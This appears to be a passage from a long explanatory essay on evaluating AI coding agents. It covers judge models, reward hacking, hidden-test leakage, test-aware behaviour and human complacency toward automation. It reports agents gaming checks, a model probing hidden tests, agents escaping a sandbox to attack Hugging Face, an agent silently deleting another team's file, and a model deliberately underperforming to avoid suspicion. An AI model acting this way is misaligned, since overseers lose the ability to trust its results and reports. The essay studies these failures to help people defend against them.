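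Narrower questions also help. A team can ask whether Slack refused Maria's sign-in at 17:05 instead of whether the administrator would be satisfied. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), a judge model and human raters agreed almost perfectly about whether an agent had reached specific subgoals, though on a sample of only 73. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports strong agreement on narrow checks of coding agents, such as file reading and resource use, but its judges struggled to decide whether an agent had followed its instructions throughout a long log.

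Even with a checklist, Advani's judges kept relying on signs that the agent had finished. If a question is narrow enough, an ordinary program can often answer it without a judge. But narrow criteria, like scenarios, cover only what somebody thought of.

A judge with tools can gather its own evidence. It could look up Maria's permissions in the simulated Google Drive, so the answer wouldn't depend on the judge's assumptions about Okta. There is still little direct evidence for such judges, but *trajectory-judge* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which a judge that inspected intermediate work outperformed a plain judge model.

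In Advani's data, building a check into the scenario also seems to help. False claims of success made up nearly half of the agents' failures in airline and retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could verify the result. With only one such set of tasks, the data can't establish that the check caused the difference. A judge with tools also has to run the right query, and it won't check for open sessions if it starts from the assumption that Okta closes them.

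Formal proof removes the need for a judge if someone can state the requirement mathematically. A proof checker, usually a fairly small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the previous ones, so it doesn't matter which model wrote it. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), by Xuejun Yang and colleagues, gives some idea of how well this can work. They fed random programs to a range of compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, and found errors in all of them. In CompCert, which has a mathematical proof of correctness, the wrong translations they found came from parts the proof didn't cover.

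For the access-removal software, a proof might establish that the program always sends a request to close every account on its list, but not that Slack will act on the request or that the list includes the access key Maria created last year. Someone still has to read the specification and decide whether it requires the right behavior, which is direct inspection again, though usually of a much shorter text.

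## What happens when AI agents are optimised against the score

A judge model's mistakes do more harm when agents optimise against the score than when people only read it. In a software factory, agents revise the code until the score rises, and the team may keep whichever version scores best. Any gap or error in the judge, the scenarios or the simulated services can then help a bad version get the best score.

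The British economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975, when central banks were trying to manage inflation through the money supply. He observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. People usually quote Goodhart's law in a later version by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

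The mechanism is easiest to see if the score has two parts:

score = true quality + everything else that raises the score

The version with the highest score is high in true quality, in other factors that affect the score, or in both. If the candidates differ mainly in quality, most of the gain in score reflects better quality. Early on, when the software has obvious faults, fixing them is probably the easiest way to raise the score. Once they are fixed, a larger share of any further gain may come from those other factors.

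A score can rise without the software getting better if a version scores well by chance, agents exploit a weak check, or the software or the model that wrote it behaves differently when it detects a test.

### The best of 20 builds

Suppose agents produce 20 builds, or versions, of the access-removal software overnight. All of them truly satisfy users 90% of the time. The team runs each build once through 100 hidden scenarios, and a perfect judge marks the results. If failures are independent, the scores will scatter around 90% with a standard deviation of

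√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points.

The highest of 20 draws from a bell curve lies about 1.87 standard deviations above the average. The winning build should therefore score about

90% + 1.87 × 3% ≈ 95.6%.

The bell curve is an approximation, and the exact figure is 95.2%. By either figure, the winner appears to fail about half as often as it really does, even though no agent cheated and the judge made no mistakes.

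Selection works better when the builds differ in quality. If the rates at which they truly satisfy users also vary by about 3 points around 90%, the winner will score nearly 97% on average and truly satisfy users about 93% of the time. The team has found a better build, but half of the apparent gain is luck. Luck adds more when there are more candidates. The best of 400 builds that all truly satisfy users 90% of the time would score about 97.6%.

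A team can make the same mistake by retrying until everything passes. Software with a true pass rate of 95% passes all 30 independent scenarios about 21% of the time. If agents make ten changes that don't affect quality and rerun the scenarios after each one, the chance of at least one clean pass is 91%. StrongDM's rule that scenarios must "stay passing" helps if it requires several clean passes in a row on the same code. The same software would get three in a row about 1% of the time.

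### How hidden scenarios leak

Agents that can read the scenarios can write code that handles only those cases, much as StrongDM's agents once passed tests with `return true`. Hiding the scenarios forces them to write code that also handles cases they haven't seen, but it doesn't necessarily make cheating easy to spot. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents programming problems in an environment where they could easily edit the tests or write in the expected answers. Hidden tests did very little to improve the detection of cheating, while an AI judge did well in clear cases. One likely reason hidden tests helped so little is that an honest attempt with a bug can fail them too.

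Each failure the factory reports also reveals something about the hidden scenarios. Suppose the agents learn that Tom could still read the company's tickets after a ten-minute Jira outage. A good repair would keep trying until Jira came back, but a narrower one that kept trying for only fifteen minutes would also pass the scenario. The next report would then cover some other case. After fifty rounds, the agents may have code that passes every scenario in the collection but fails when Jira is down for an hour.

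This can happen even if the agents see only the overall score, because they can keep each change that raises it and drop the rest. Withholding more detailed results slows this down, but it also makes real faults harder to fix.

Agents may also look for the tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the automatic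 scorer. An ordinary coding agent may be much less inclined to try this, since those agents were taking a test of hacking, but a team that keeps its scenarios in another folder on the same machine is still relying on its agents not to look there.

To fix this, the team can choose a build using the old scenarios, then test it once on new ones that played no part in building or choosing it. In the example with 20 equal builds, the winner's score should fall back to about 90%. Once the team sends the failures from this test to the agents, the new scenarios count as old ones, and the next release needs another set.

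Fresh scenarios are expensive if people write them. A hundred give a margin of error of about 6 points, and reducing that to 2 points takes nearly 900. AI models can write scenarios more cheaply, but they may repeat the same few situations with different names. Changing the name in a scenario from Maria to Ana would expose code that handles only Maria, but not code that ignores contractors.

### Agents that exploit a weak check

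Reward hacking means getting a high score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. It differs from passing a check by luck because an agent that has found a weakness in the check can use it again on the next task.

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. The tracker reports the share of runs in which current models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, the scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times.

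| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0–19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Gray Swan counted cases where an agent tampered with the scorer, reached a goal in a way that undermined that goal, or crossed a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and didn't report this. Someone who measured only the free space would have called the job a success.

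The differences between models are large enough to affect which one a team should use. At Astra's rate, about 7 of the 931 changes Twill merged in November would involve cheating, compared with about 585 at Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate. The real numbers would probably be lower, since a test of cheating has to leave a way to cheat and many ordinary tasks don't. Gray Swan's definition also covers misconduct that has little to do with fooling a score. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so the ranking among the best models is uncertain. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

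*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study from the security company Dreadnode, shows how much cheating can raise a score. The study tested 22 models on 23 hacking puzzles and audited 1,518 attempts. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but this included passes obtained by cheating, such as looking up published solutions. Models solved only 26.1% of the puzzles without cheating. Telling models not to cheat reduced the cheating rate, from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest instructions. But four models cheated more when told not to, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test's own infrastructure.

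Agents can also pick up cheats from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When Vaid told agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. If a factory keeps rejected attempts in a shared record so that agents can learn from failure, the agents may also learn to cheat from it.

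Penalising cheating during training has a similar drawback. It can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor doesn't detect, as Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*. They instead confine what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, then remove those parameters after training. This also prevented some cheating that the monitor had missed, but so far they have tried it only with small models and simple monitors.

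### Training that makes models side with the grader

Models learn some of these habits in training. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model may learn to do the tasks well, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards good work, nobody can tell from the results which of these the model has learned.

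Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether a model follows its grader or OpenAI's leadership when their preferences conflict. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from four points in one training run. For each test, they trained two copies of a version on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred single quotation marks in code and leadership that preferred double ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy then wrote code in the style its documents attributed to the grader, the model was following the grader over the leadership.

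Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and leadership, the results changed comparatively little over the run.

Højmark and colleagues then tested whether the model would break a promise, which is more serious than a choice about quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, and then faced a task that it could complete only by using the tool. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and a leadership that wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when these preferences were reversed. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

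This is good evidence that training can make a model's honesty depend on what it expects its grader to reward. It comes from a single training run, mostly short tasks, and model versions without safety training, so it doesn't show how often this happens in the models that software teams use. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on the open model Olmo 3 during a training course and found no such effect. Olmo may not have this tendency, but Højmark and colleagues warn that a null result on a new model could also mean that the set-up was poor. They needed many attempts to get their own documents to work.

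Such a habit can spread through a process that resembles natural selection, in which training makes a behaviour more common if it earns above-average reward. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared predictions with results across 318 training runs, and found that a behaviour's starting frequency and reward advantage together predicted its later frequency better than starting frequency alone. As a hypothetical example, suppose a shortcut appears in 1% of attempts and its odds double every hundred rounds of training. After 700 rounds, it would appear in about 56% of attempts. If the reward worked against the shortcut, the same process would make it rarer.

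Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for measuring these pressures. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. Guessing what the grader will reward can work almost anywhere, whereas a trick for one company's test files works only in that company's tests. This is a problem for developers because varied training is also the standard remedy for a model that has learned the wrong cue. The framework describes which traits grow during training, not how common reward-seeking is in finished models. A software factory also usually revises code without retraining the model, so the model's habits needn't get worse as the factory runs.

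### Volkswagen's defeat device

Reward-seeking doesn't always lead to cheating. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) gives the example of a model that could rig its tests but doesn't, because a grader would probably notice. The developer gets the intended result, but only while the model expects someone to check. Similarly, Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed diesel cars to run their full emissions controls only when the software detected a test.

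In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University measured the exhaust of three diesel cars for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation. They put two Volkswagens through the official laboratory test, then drove them on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. The American limit for nitrogen oxides was 0.043 grams per kilometre.

| Car | Laboratory (g/km) | Road, average by route (g/km) |
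|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 0.022 | 0.61–1.5 |
| Volkswagen Passat | 0.016 | 0.34–0.67 |

Both cars passed comfortably in the laboratory. On the road, the Jetta emitted 14 to 35 times the limit and the Passat roughly 8 to 16 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed near or below the limit there, so faulty equipment was an unlikely explanation.

The researchers weren't looking for cheating and didn't know why the emissions were high. Volkswagen first blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulator found that emissions on the road were still too high. In September 2015, after regulators had threatened to withhold approval for the next year's models, the company admitted that its software detected the test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the software used signs such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure.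 The software, which was in about 11 million cars worldwide, ran the full emission controls in the laboratory and reduced them on the road.

More laboratory tests would have produced more passes. The laboratory procedure was public and always the same, so it was easy to recognise. Simulated services can be just as easy to recognise, since their addresses differ from the real ones and their employees are invented. An agent could write a defeat device for the access-removal software without intending to deceive. It might add a "test mode" that removes Maria's access at once in the simulated Jira, while removals in the real Jira go through a slower queue that nobody has tested. The equivalent of the road test would be to check, in the real services, whether the accounts of a few employees who left last week still work.

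There is evidence that AI models recognise tests and adjust to them. Højmark and colleagues show a transcript in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treats a conflict between grader and user as a test and submits the code the user would prefer. They chose their transcripts to illustrate the point, so the transcripts don't show how often this happens. They also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. Another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, obtained a task's correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

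In these cases, models changed their own behaviour. A closer parallel to Volkswagen would be a coding agent building a product that behaves well only in simulation, which these cases don't show.

### Work written to look right

People who read the work can be fooled too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models on feedback that rewarded convincing answers, then gave people a few minutes to judge the models' work. The training made the models better at persuading people without making them better at the tasks. On programming problems, the share of wrong solutions that people accepted rose by about 18 percentage points.

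Reports about the work can go wrong in the same way. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained an AI auditor to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. When they scored each investigation separately, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to describe conclusions it hadn't established. Having a judge compare two investigations of the same model worked better, and including harmless models among those investigated kept false alarms low. A person who reads an agent's account of its own changes similarly needs to compare it with something else, such as the code or the log.

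Reading an agent's reasoning helps catch cheating but misses some of it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) cites a benchmark in which the model's reasoning included an explicit rationale in 72% of reward-hacking episodes. In the other 28%, a reader would have had to recognise the cheat from what the agent did.

A human reader still has one advantage over the judge model, because agents get far fewer chances to learn what she misses. Agents in a factory may test their work against the judge thousands of times a day, while she reads a few changes a week. Her advantage shrinks if her approvals become training data, and the models may already have learned from other people's approvals what tends to persuade a reader.

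A misleading name can be enough to deceive someone reading the work. Moritz Contag and colleagues examined Volkswagen's engine code for *How They Did It* (2017) and found the logic that recognised the laboratory test. The documentation called it an acoustic function, so an engineer with no reason for suspicion could have assumed it concerned engine noise and read no further.

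## Why scrutiny fades when automation keeps succeeding

Volkswagen's misleading label could deceive only someone who was reading the code, and after months of good scores, a team may have nobody doing that. Psychologists have studied this problem since the Second World War, first in radar operators and later in pilots, radiologists and drivers. They have found several reasons why people miss failures in a system that seldom fails. Some involve the limits of attention, but checking a reliable system less can also be sensible.

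### Watching for something rare

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why its radar operators missed submarines late in a patrol. *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) describes the laboratory version of their job that Norman Mackworth built to find out. Participants watched a pointer move round a blank clock face, one small step a second, for two hours. The pointer jumped two steps about a dozen times in each half hour, and participants had to press a key each time. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in every half hour after that.

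Later researchers have reproduced this decline many times, though they disagree about whether people drift off because the task is dull or tire because it is hard. The decline matters most for someone who approves an agent's actions all afternoon. An engineer who glances at a satisfaction score twice a day isn't keeping a two-hour watch, but another of Mackworth's results applies to her more directly. In follow-up experiments, performance hardly declined when people were told after each signal whether they had caught it. The engineer can't get that feedback about silent defects, because nobody knows they are there.

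People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. When tools were rare, the volunteers learned that the answer was nearly always "no" and gave up searching sooner.

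In 2007, Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let people correct their previous answer, and this effect almost disappeared, which suggests that many of the misses were hasty key presses. But Wolfe's group then used more realistic luggage images and found that people still missed rare targets when they could correct themselves. The best evidence comes from a hospital, where Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped mammograms with known outcomes into radiologists' ordinary work. Cancer is rare in that work, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a batch where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

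A code reviewer faces a similar change as agents improve. Suppose, for illustration, that she misses faults at the rates in Wolfe's luggage experiment. If 100 of 1,000 changes are faulty, she misses 16. If the agents improve until only ten are faulty, she misses three. She now misses a larger share of the faults, but the product is still better because fewer get through. Her decline does harm mainly when someone still relies on her to catch 84% of faults.

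### When there is other work to do

Mackworth's participants only had to watch. People who oversee automation usually have other work too, and often the automation is there to free them for it. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh studied this situation in two experiments with 40 people in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993).

Participants flew a simple flight simulation on a personal computer in 30-minute sessions. They kept a marker on target by hand and managed the fuel. An automatic routine monitored the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions, and participants had to step in whenever it missed one. For some people, the routine caught the same share of malfunctions throughout, either about 88% or about 56%. For others, it switched between those two rates every ten minutes.

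People caught about 82% of the malfunctions the automation missed when its reliability kept changing, compared with about 33% when its reliability stayed constant. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. High reliability alone can't explain it, because the constant-reliability group included people whose automation missed nearly half of all malfunctions, so the steadiness of the automation seems to have mattered too.

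When Parasuraman and colleagues removed the other tasks and left only the gauges, people detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. So the malfunctions were easy to see, and participants who also had the other tasks missed them because they were attending to the marker and the fuel.

Real automation fails much less often than once in every eight attempts. Molloy and Parasuraman came closer to realistic conditions in 1996 by having the automated routine fail only once in a session. Fewer people noticed the failure when it came late than when it came early. But these experiments were short and their volunteers had no stake in the outcome. Someone who will have to repair the damage may watch more carefully.

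Research on driving gives similar but less consistent results. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review, concludes that automation can make drivers more aware of their surroundings than manual driving does if they are motivated to look for things, but less aware if they turn to other tasks. A highly automated car gives them more opportunity to turn to other tasks than cruise control, which still requires them to watch the road. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on partial automation as mixed, with a marked increase in glances away from the road in some studies but not in others.

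Trust helps determine where people look. Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray (1996) found that people running a simulated milk-pasteurising plant monitored a pump less the more they trusted it, and that they based this trust on how the pump behaved. In similar experiments, John Lee and Moray (1992) found that trust dropped when a fault appeared and then recovered gradually. Adjusting trust this way is reasonable, but it depends on people seeing the faults, and trust in a software factory can keep growing however many defects go unnoticed.

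### Following a wrong recommendation

With automation bias, unlike complacency, people may follow the machine even when they have the evidence in front of them. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task with gauges to watch. Some also had an automated aid that alerted them when something needed attention. The experimenters told them that the gauges were always right and that the aid was very reliable but not perfect.

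When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it responded only 59% of the time. Students without an aid responded to 97% of the same events. Psychologists call it an omission error when a person misses an event because the aid didn't report it, and a commission error when a person acts on the aid's wrong advice. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, the students did it about 65% of the time.

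An engineer could make either error with a judge model. She makes an omission error if she never opens Tom's trajectory because the judge didn't flag it. She makes a commission error if she opens it, sees Tom reading the company's tickets the next morning, and still releases the software because the judge had passed the run.

Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome it. Automation bias, they concluded, affects teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevent it. So the basic findings of the 1990s have held up beyond student volunteers. In some experiments, people looked at the readings that contradicted the automation and followed its advice anyway, apparently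 without taking in what they saw. Parasuraman and Manzey therefore rejected the idea that biased people are merely too lazy to check.

### How people cope when automation fails

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Manzey combined 18 experiments comparing lower and higher degrees of automation. A higher degree meant that the machine either took over a later stage of the work, such as choosing an action instead of only analysing information, or did more within a stage. The studies reported their results too differently for an ordinary meta-analysis, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each study and calculated how closely the ranks agreed, on a scale from −1 to +1.

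| What the studies measured | Number of studies | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of what the system was doing | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation was associated with better results during normal operation and worse results when people suddenly had to do the work themselves. The evidence is strongest for the better results during normal operation. The result for workload just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the studies disagreed, with two finding that more automation meant more work.

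Onnasch and colleagues also found a much steeper trade-off in the studies where automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. In those studies, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. If this held generally, it would be worrying for software factories, where automation has long chosen actions. But the figure seems to rest on only two experiments, both by members of the same research group, which is too little evidence for a general rule.

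Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments of this kind can predict what happens in complex workplaces. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that nobody can deduce their behaviour from simple laboratory tasks. In 2020 they reported that the predicted trade-off did not appear among nuclear power plant operators in a realistic simulator. This result matters because the operators were trained professionals working with familiar equipment, but a nuclear control room is hardly more like a software team than a student's flight simulator is.

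The breakdowns in the meta-analysis were also obvious ones, in which the automation stopped and somebody had to take over. They are better evidence about how people recover from a failure than about whether they notice one. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this older research to people who oversee AI agents. They worry that overseers will both miss failures and struggle to recover from them, since long reliance may also erode the skills an overseer needs.

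### When checking less is the right decision

Moray, whose experiments had linked trust to monitoring, became the best-known critic of the idea of complacency. In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), he and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that researchers were inferring complacency from missed failures. Someone with three tasks can look at only one at a time, so even if she divides her attention as well as possible, a gauge will sometimes go wrong while she is looking elsewhere. She also ought to look less often at a more reliable gauge. To show that she is complacent, a researcher must show that she looks less often than an ideal monitor would.

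This is a good objection, and it applies to most of the early experiments. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey came closer to answering it in 2008. They gave engineering students an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated spacecraft cabin, and they knew which readings a person needed to verify each diagnosis. The students checked fewer readings than that. Moray could still reply that checking all the necessary readings isn't ideal either, if the aid is nearly always right and checking takes time.

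Suppose an engineer spends 10 minutes checking each change an agent makes, and her check always finds a failure if there is one. A failure she misses takes 50 hours to repair. At the start she has no idea how often the agent fails, so she treats every failure rate p between 0 and 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior).

As with test runs, the chance of n clean checks in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so high failure rates count for less as the record grows. Weighting each rate by how well it fits the record gives her expected failure probability for the next change:

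∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. Skipping the next check therefore costs her 50/(n + 2) hours on average.

| Clean checks so far | Expected failure probability | Average cost of skipping the next check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25 hours |
| 10 | 8.3% | 4 hours 10 minutes |
| 98 | 1% | 30 minutes |
| 298 | 0.33% | 10 minutes |
| 998 | 0.1% | 3 minutes |

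After 298 clean checks, a reviewer can expect to lose as much by skipping a check as by doing one, and further checks are no longer worth doing. At ten changes a day, she would reach that point in six weeks. By this calculation, she would waste the company's time if she kept checking, though a manager who saw her stop might call her complacent.

How long the engineer should keep checking depends heavily on how much time a missed failure would take up. If the software controls access to a bank's systems and a missed failure would take up 5,000 hours, she should keep checking for 29,998 changes, or about twelve years. A uniform prior is a rather pessimistic starting assumption, since it gives the first change a 50% chance of failing. An engineer who started with a better opinion of the agent would stop sooner.

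### What passing scores add after the checks stop

The calculation goes wrong once she acts on it. Suppose she stops reading after 298 clean checks and watches the satisfaction score instead. Over the following months, 10,000 more changes go through and the score stays high. She will probably feel much surer of the agent than when she stopped. If she counted every passing score as a clean check, her expected failure probability would fall from 1 in 300 to 1 in 10,300.

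But a passing score is not a clean check. Bayes' rule describes how much it should change her mind about whether a change contains a particular defect:

new odds of a defect = old odds × (chance of a pass with the defect ÷ chance of a pass without it).

If a fault would usually lower the score, the fraction is well below 1, so each pass is evidence that the fault is absent. The fraction is 1 for a silent defect, so a pass doesn't change the odds. Even after 10,000 passing scores, her estimate of how often silent defects occur should still be the one from her own 298 checks.

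She should arguably check more often, because the agent may have changed since she last checked it. Suppose its supplier releases a new version that writes silent defects into one change in 20. Each unread change would then lead to an average of two and a half hours of later repairs, fifteen times as long as a check takes. Reading the changes would save her time again, but the score would give her no reason to start. The original calculation missed this because it counted only the failure a check might catch, not what she would learn about the agent by checking.

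Some silent defects eventually show up when a customer complains or a server crashes. That gives her evidence, but often only after the defect has done damage, which will be minor the first time if she is lucky.

In June 1995, the officers of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* made more than thirty hourly checks of its position on the way from Bermuda to Boston, but none could have revealed that it was off course. Within an hour of departure, the ship's GPS receiver had lost the connection to its antenna. The receiver began estimating the position from the ship's speed and heading, and indicated the change only in small letters on its display. The autopilot steered by these estimates, and the officers plotted the ship's position from the same receiver, so the ship always appeared to be on course. After 34 hours it ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where they thought it was. An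 independent radio-navigation receiver on the bridge would have shown them the error.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an Uber operator behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. A camera inside the car filmed the operator, so investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board could measure where she had been looking. They reported their findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

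The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where the phone lay. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and passed without incident. It came on the first lap of the route, on the same stretch of road where the car hit the pedestrian about 23 minutes later.

The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. Uber's engineers hadn't programmed the software to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions with each switch. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. By design, it then delayed braking for one second, partly to avoid reacting to false alarms and partly to let the operator take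 control. The operator had looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to detect the pedestrian and begin to respond in time.

About nineteen minutes earlier, the system had alerted her that it was disengaging, and she had taken the wheel within three seconds. She could respond promptly to a failure that came with an alarm, but the only alarm for the crash sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. Similarly, someone who uses a score to decide when to look can respond quickly and competently whenever it drops and still miss every failure that leaves it unchanged.

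The NTSB describes the operator's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. She had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself, and Uber's test fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. This fits the laboratory findings well, but one crash can't confirm them. Investigators found no sign that anyone at Uber had examined recordings of her earlier trips, so there is no evidence that her attention faded over those trips, and she may have used her phone from the start. The NTSB also calls the 26.5-second look deliberate, and watching television at work is closer to ordinary misconduct than to a lapse of vigilance, though few people would try it while steering a car by hand.

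Uber's managers had cut back their own checking too. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record anything unusual on a laptop. Uber then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and removed the second person, which let it run more cars with the same staff. The remaining operator had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and she no longer had a colleague who might have noticed the pedestrian or objected to the television show.

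The cameras could have made up for some of this, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Even these few reviews identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Managers therefore knew that some operators used their phones, and could have found out how many by reviewing more recordings.

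Uber had received no complaints about this operator and had never reprimanded her. It had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative. This clean record is weak evidence that she watched the road, because it would have looked the same if she had watched her phone on all 73 trips. Her managers trusted her because they had seen no problems, much as she trusted the car.

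Uber had also switched off a safeguard that didn't depend on anyone's attention, the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking. It was disabled in self-driving mode because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other, and the car had no way to prioritise braking commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its system switched on, varying the pedestrian's movements slightly. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 miles an hour before hitting her in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but even a less favourable result might have saved her life.

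The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the car. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, and it attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The division had no safety department, and its head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber put a second person back in each car. It also installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor, who reviews the video.

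In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

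## What studies of people overseeing AI show

Most of what psychologists know about complacency comes from studies of people watching gauges, scans or roads. Someone overseeing a coding agent can also read the agent's code, run it and ask the agent questions. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well programmers use those options when the agent's work contains a fault that automatic checks don't catch.

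### Thirty-six programmers and a coding agent

The 36 participants were 19 to 35 years old, and most described their Python as intermediate. Each did six short programming tasks, in two rounds of three. In every task a coding agent wrote one function, and the participant had to get it through automatic checks before handing it in. Each round had one task where the agent's code was correct, one where it had a silent defect, and one where it failed the checks and a comment explained the problem. The researchers told everyone at the start that the checks covered only basic functionality.

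Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were barely more confident when they had fixed the defect, so a manager couldn't have found the faulty work by asking people how sure they were.

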